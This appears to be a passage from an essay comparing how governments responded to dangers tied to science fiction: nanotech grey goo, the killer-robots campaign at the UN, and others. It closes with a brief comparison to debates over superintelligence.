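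The final report came out in July 2004 and recommended that regulators treat chemicals in the form of nanoparticles as new substances, and that companies avoid releasing them into the environment until scientists knew more. The Register (2004) attributed much of the report's cautious tone to the earlier row over genetically modified food. The European Union later required labels on cosmetics that contain nanomaterials. Governments did practically nothing about self-replicating machines, and so far this has done no harm.

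### Who brought the Terminator to Geneva?

The campaign against autonomous weapons is the only case in which a researcher set out to study how science fiction affected the politics. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners and observed their main events. *The SkyNet factor* (2014), her earlier article in Good Authority, reports some of what she saw. It describes how a small group of scientists and philosophers asked established disarmament organisations for help and were refused. The organisations worried that people would regard the subject as science fiction or accuse them of exploiting Hollywood fears. They did not launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots until April 2013, about six years after scientists began raising the alarm.

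This is the clearest sign in any of the four cases that dismissing a concern as science fiction caused a delay. But it was campaigners who held back, because they expected ridicule. Governments moved quickly once they were asked to. In May 2014, thirteen months after the campaign's launch, delegates from 87 countries discussed the weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva.

Carpenter found that none of the campaigners mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in their statements on the floor of that meeting. It was a legal expert, Nils Melzer, who opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2*, and he promised to be objective and not to demonise the weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thinks such weapons might spare civilians, accused the campaign of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Journalists had been referring to the films since at least 2007. The Wall Street Journal's headline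 on the meeting was about "Judgment Day", and Reuters printed a picture of a Terminator.

The campaigners chose the name "killer robots" themselves, partly because people would have made the comparison anyway. One veteran of disarmament campaigns explained the choice with a line from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". They then worked hard to undo the name's effect. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, their first press release said they were not talking about the Terminator, and with diplomats they used phrases such as "meaningful human control". Surveys had found that the name made almost no difference to what Americans thought of the weapons.

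Carpenter's account is sympathetic to the campaign and relies a good deal on campaigners' own explanations. They were less strict about avoiding film references than she suggests. Her references include "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", an article on the campaign's website by its coordinator, Mary Wareham, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", which Wareham wrote for Human Rights Watch the week before the Geneva meeting. In Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), Carpenter discusses a *Terminator* video that Tom Malinowski, then Human Rights Watch's director in Washington, made in a personal capacity to argue for a ban. Still, the pattern she describes at the United Nations is plausible, because supporters of a ban gain little by reminding diplomats of a film that opponents can use to make them look hysterical.

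Ridicule was not needed to block a treaty on autonomous weapons. Experts disagreed about whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian, and governments with large armies did not want to give up a weapon that their rivals might keep. By December 2024, ten years of talks had produced no binding agreement. That month, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further consultations and three, including Russia, voted against.

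### What four cases can show

| Danger | Association with fiction | Expert agreement | Could anyone measure it? | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins to military computers | Strong, through *WarGames* | High among the few specialists | Yes, by examining the computers | Directive within 15 months |
| Asteroid impact | Strong, through novels and the films of 1998 | High on the odds, low on how to deflect one | Yes, from craters and telescopes | Small search programme, which met its main goal by 2011 |
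| Grey goo | Strong, through *Prey* | Most thought it impossible or remote | No | Nothing on self-replicating machines, but some rules for nanoparticles |
| Autonomous weapons | Very strong, through *The Terminator* | Divided | Partly, by testing machines | Talks from 2014, with no treaty by the end of 2024 |

Association with fiction is strong in every row, so it can't explain why the results differ. It could still have slowed all four down. Testing that would require comparing them with similar dangers that nobody had made films about, and a good match is hard to think of.

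Expert agreement fits the results better. Governments acted on the two dangers that specialists agreed were real, did nothing about the one that most of them rejected, and kept talking about the one that divided them. But experts tend to agree about things they can measure, so the table can't show whether agreement or measurement mattered more. It also can't separate either from the burden of acting. Looking for asteroids took a few million dollars a year and threatened nobody's business, while a ban on autonomous weapons would constrain the most powerful armies in the world. Climate change is a reason not to put too much weight on agreement. Scientists can measure it and are nearly unanimous about its cause, yet strong laws have been hard to pass, and telling people about the consensus did little to change their support for such laws.

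With four cases and at least four possible causes, there is some support for almost any theory. The cases are also well known because something came of them. A warning that officials laughed at and then forgot would have left no directive, survey or campaign for a historian to write about, so this list probably understates the effect of ridicule. Much of the evidence also comes from people who were involved, including Chapman, who wanted money for the search, and Drexler, who was defending his life's work.

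The cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims. *WarGames* is enough to disprove the idea that a film always makes officials dismiss a danger. The asteroid case shows that people may laugh at a danger even when there are good numbers on it, and the grey goo case shows that people who dismiss a frightening story may turn out to be right.

Superintelligence is least like asteroids, because scientists can estimate the odds of an impact by counting craters but have no comparable record for superintelligence. It is more like nanotechnology in 2003, when eminent people, including Smalley and Drexler, argued about an assembler that did not exist. But most nanotechnology researchers doubted that runaway replicators were possible, whereas most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 wanted more work on safety. AI researchers can also experiment on the systems that precede superintelligence,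 so they have a better chance than Smalley and Drexler did of settling some of their disagreements before the technology arrives.
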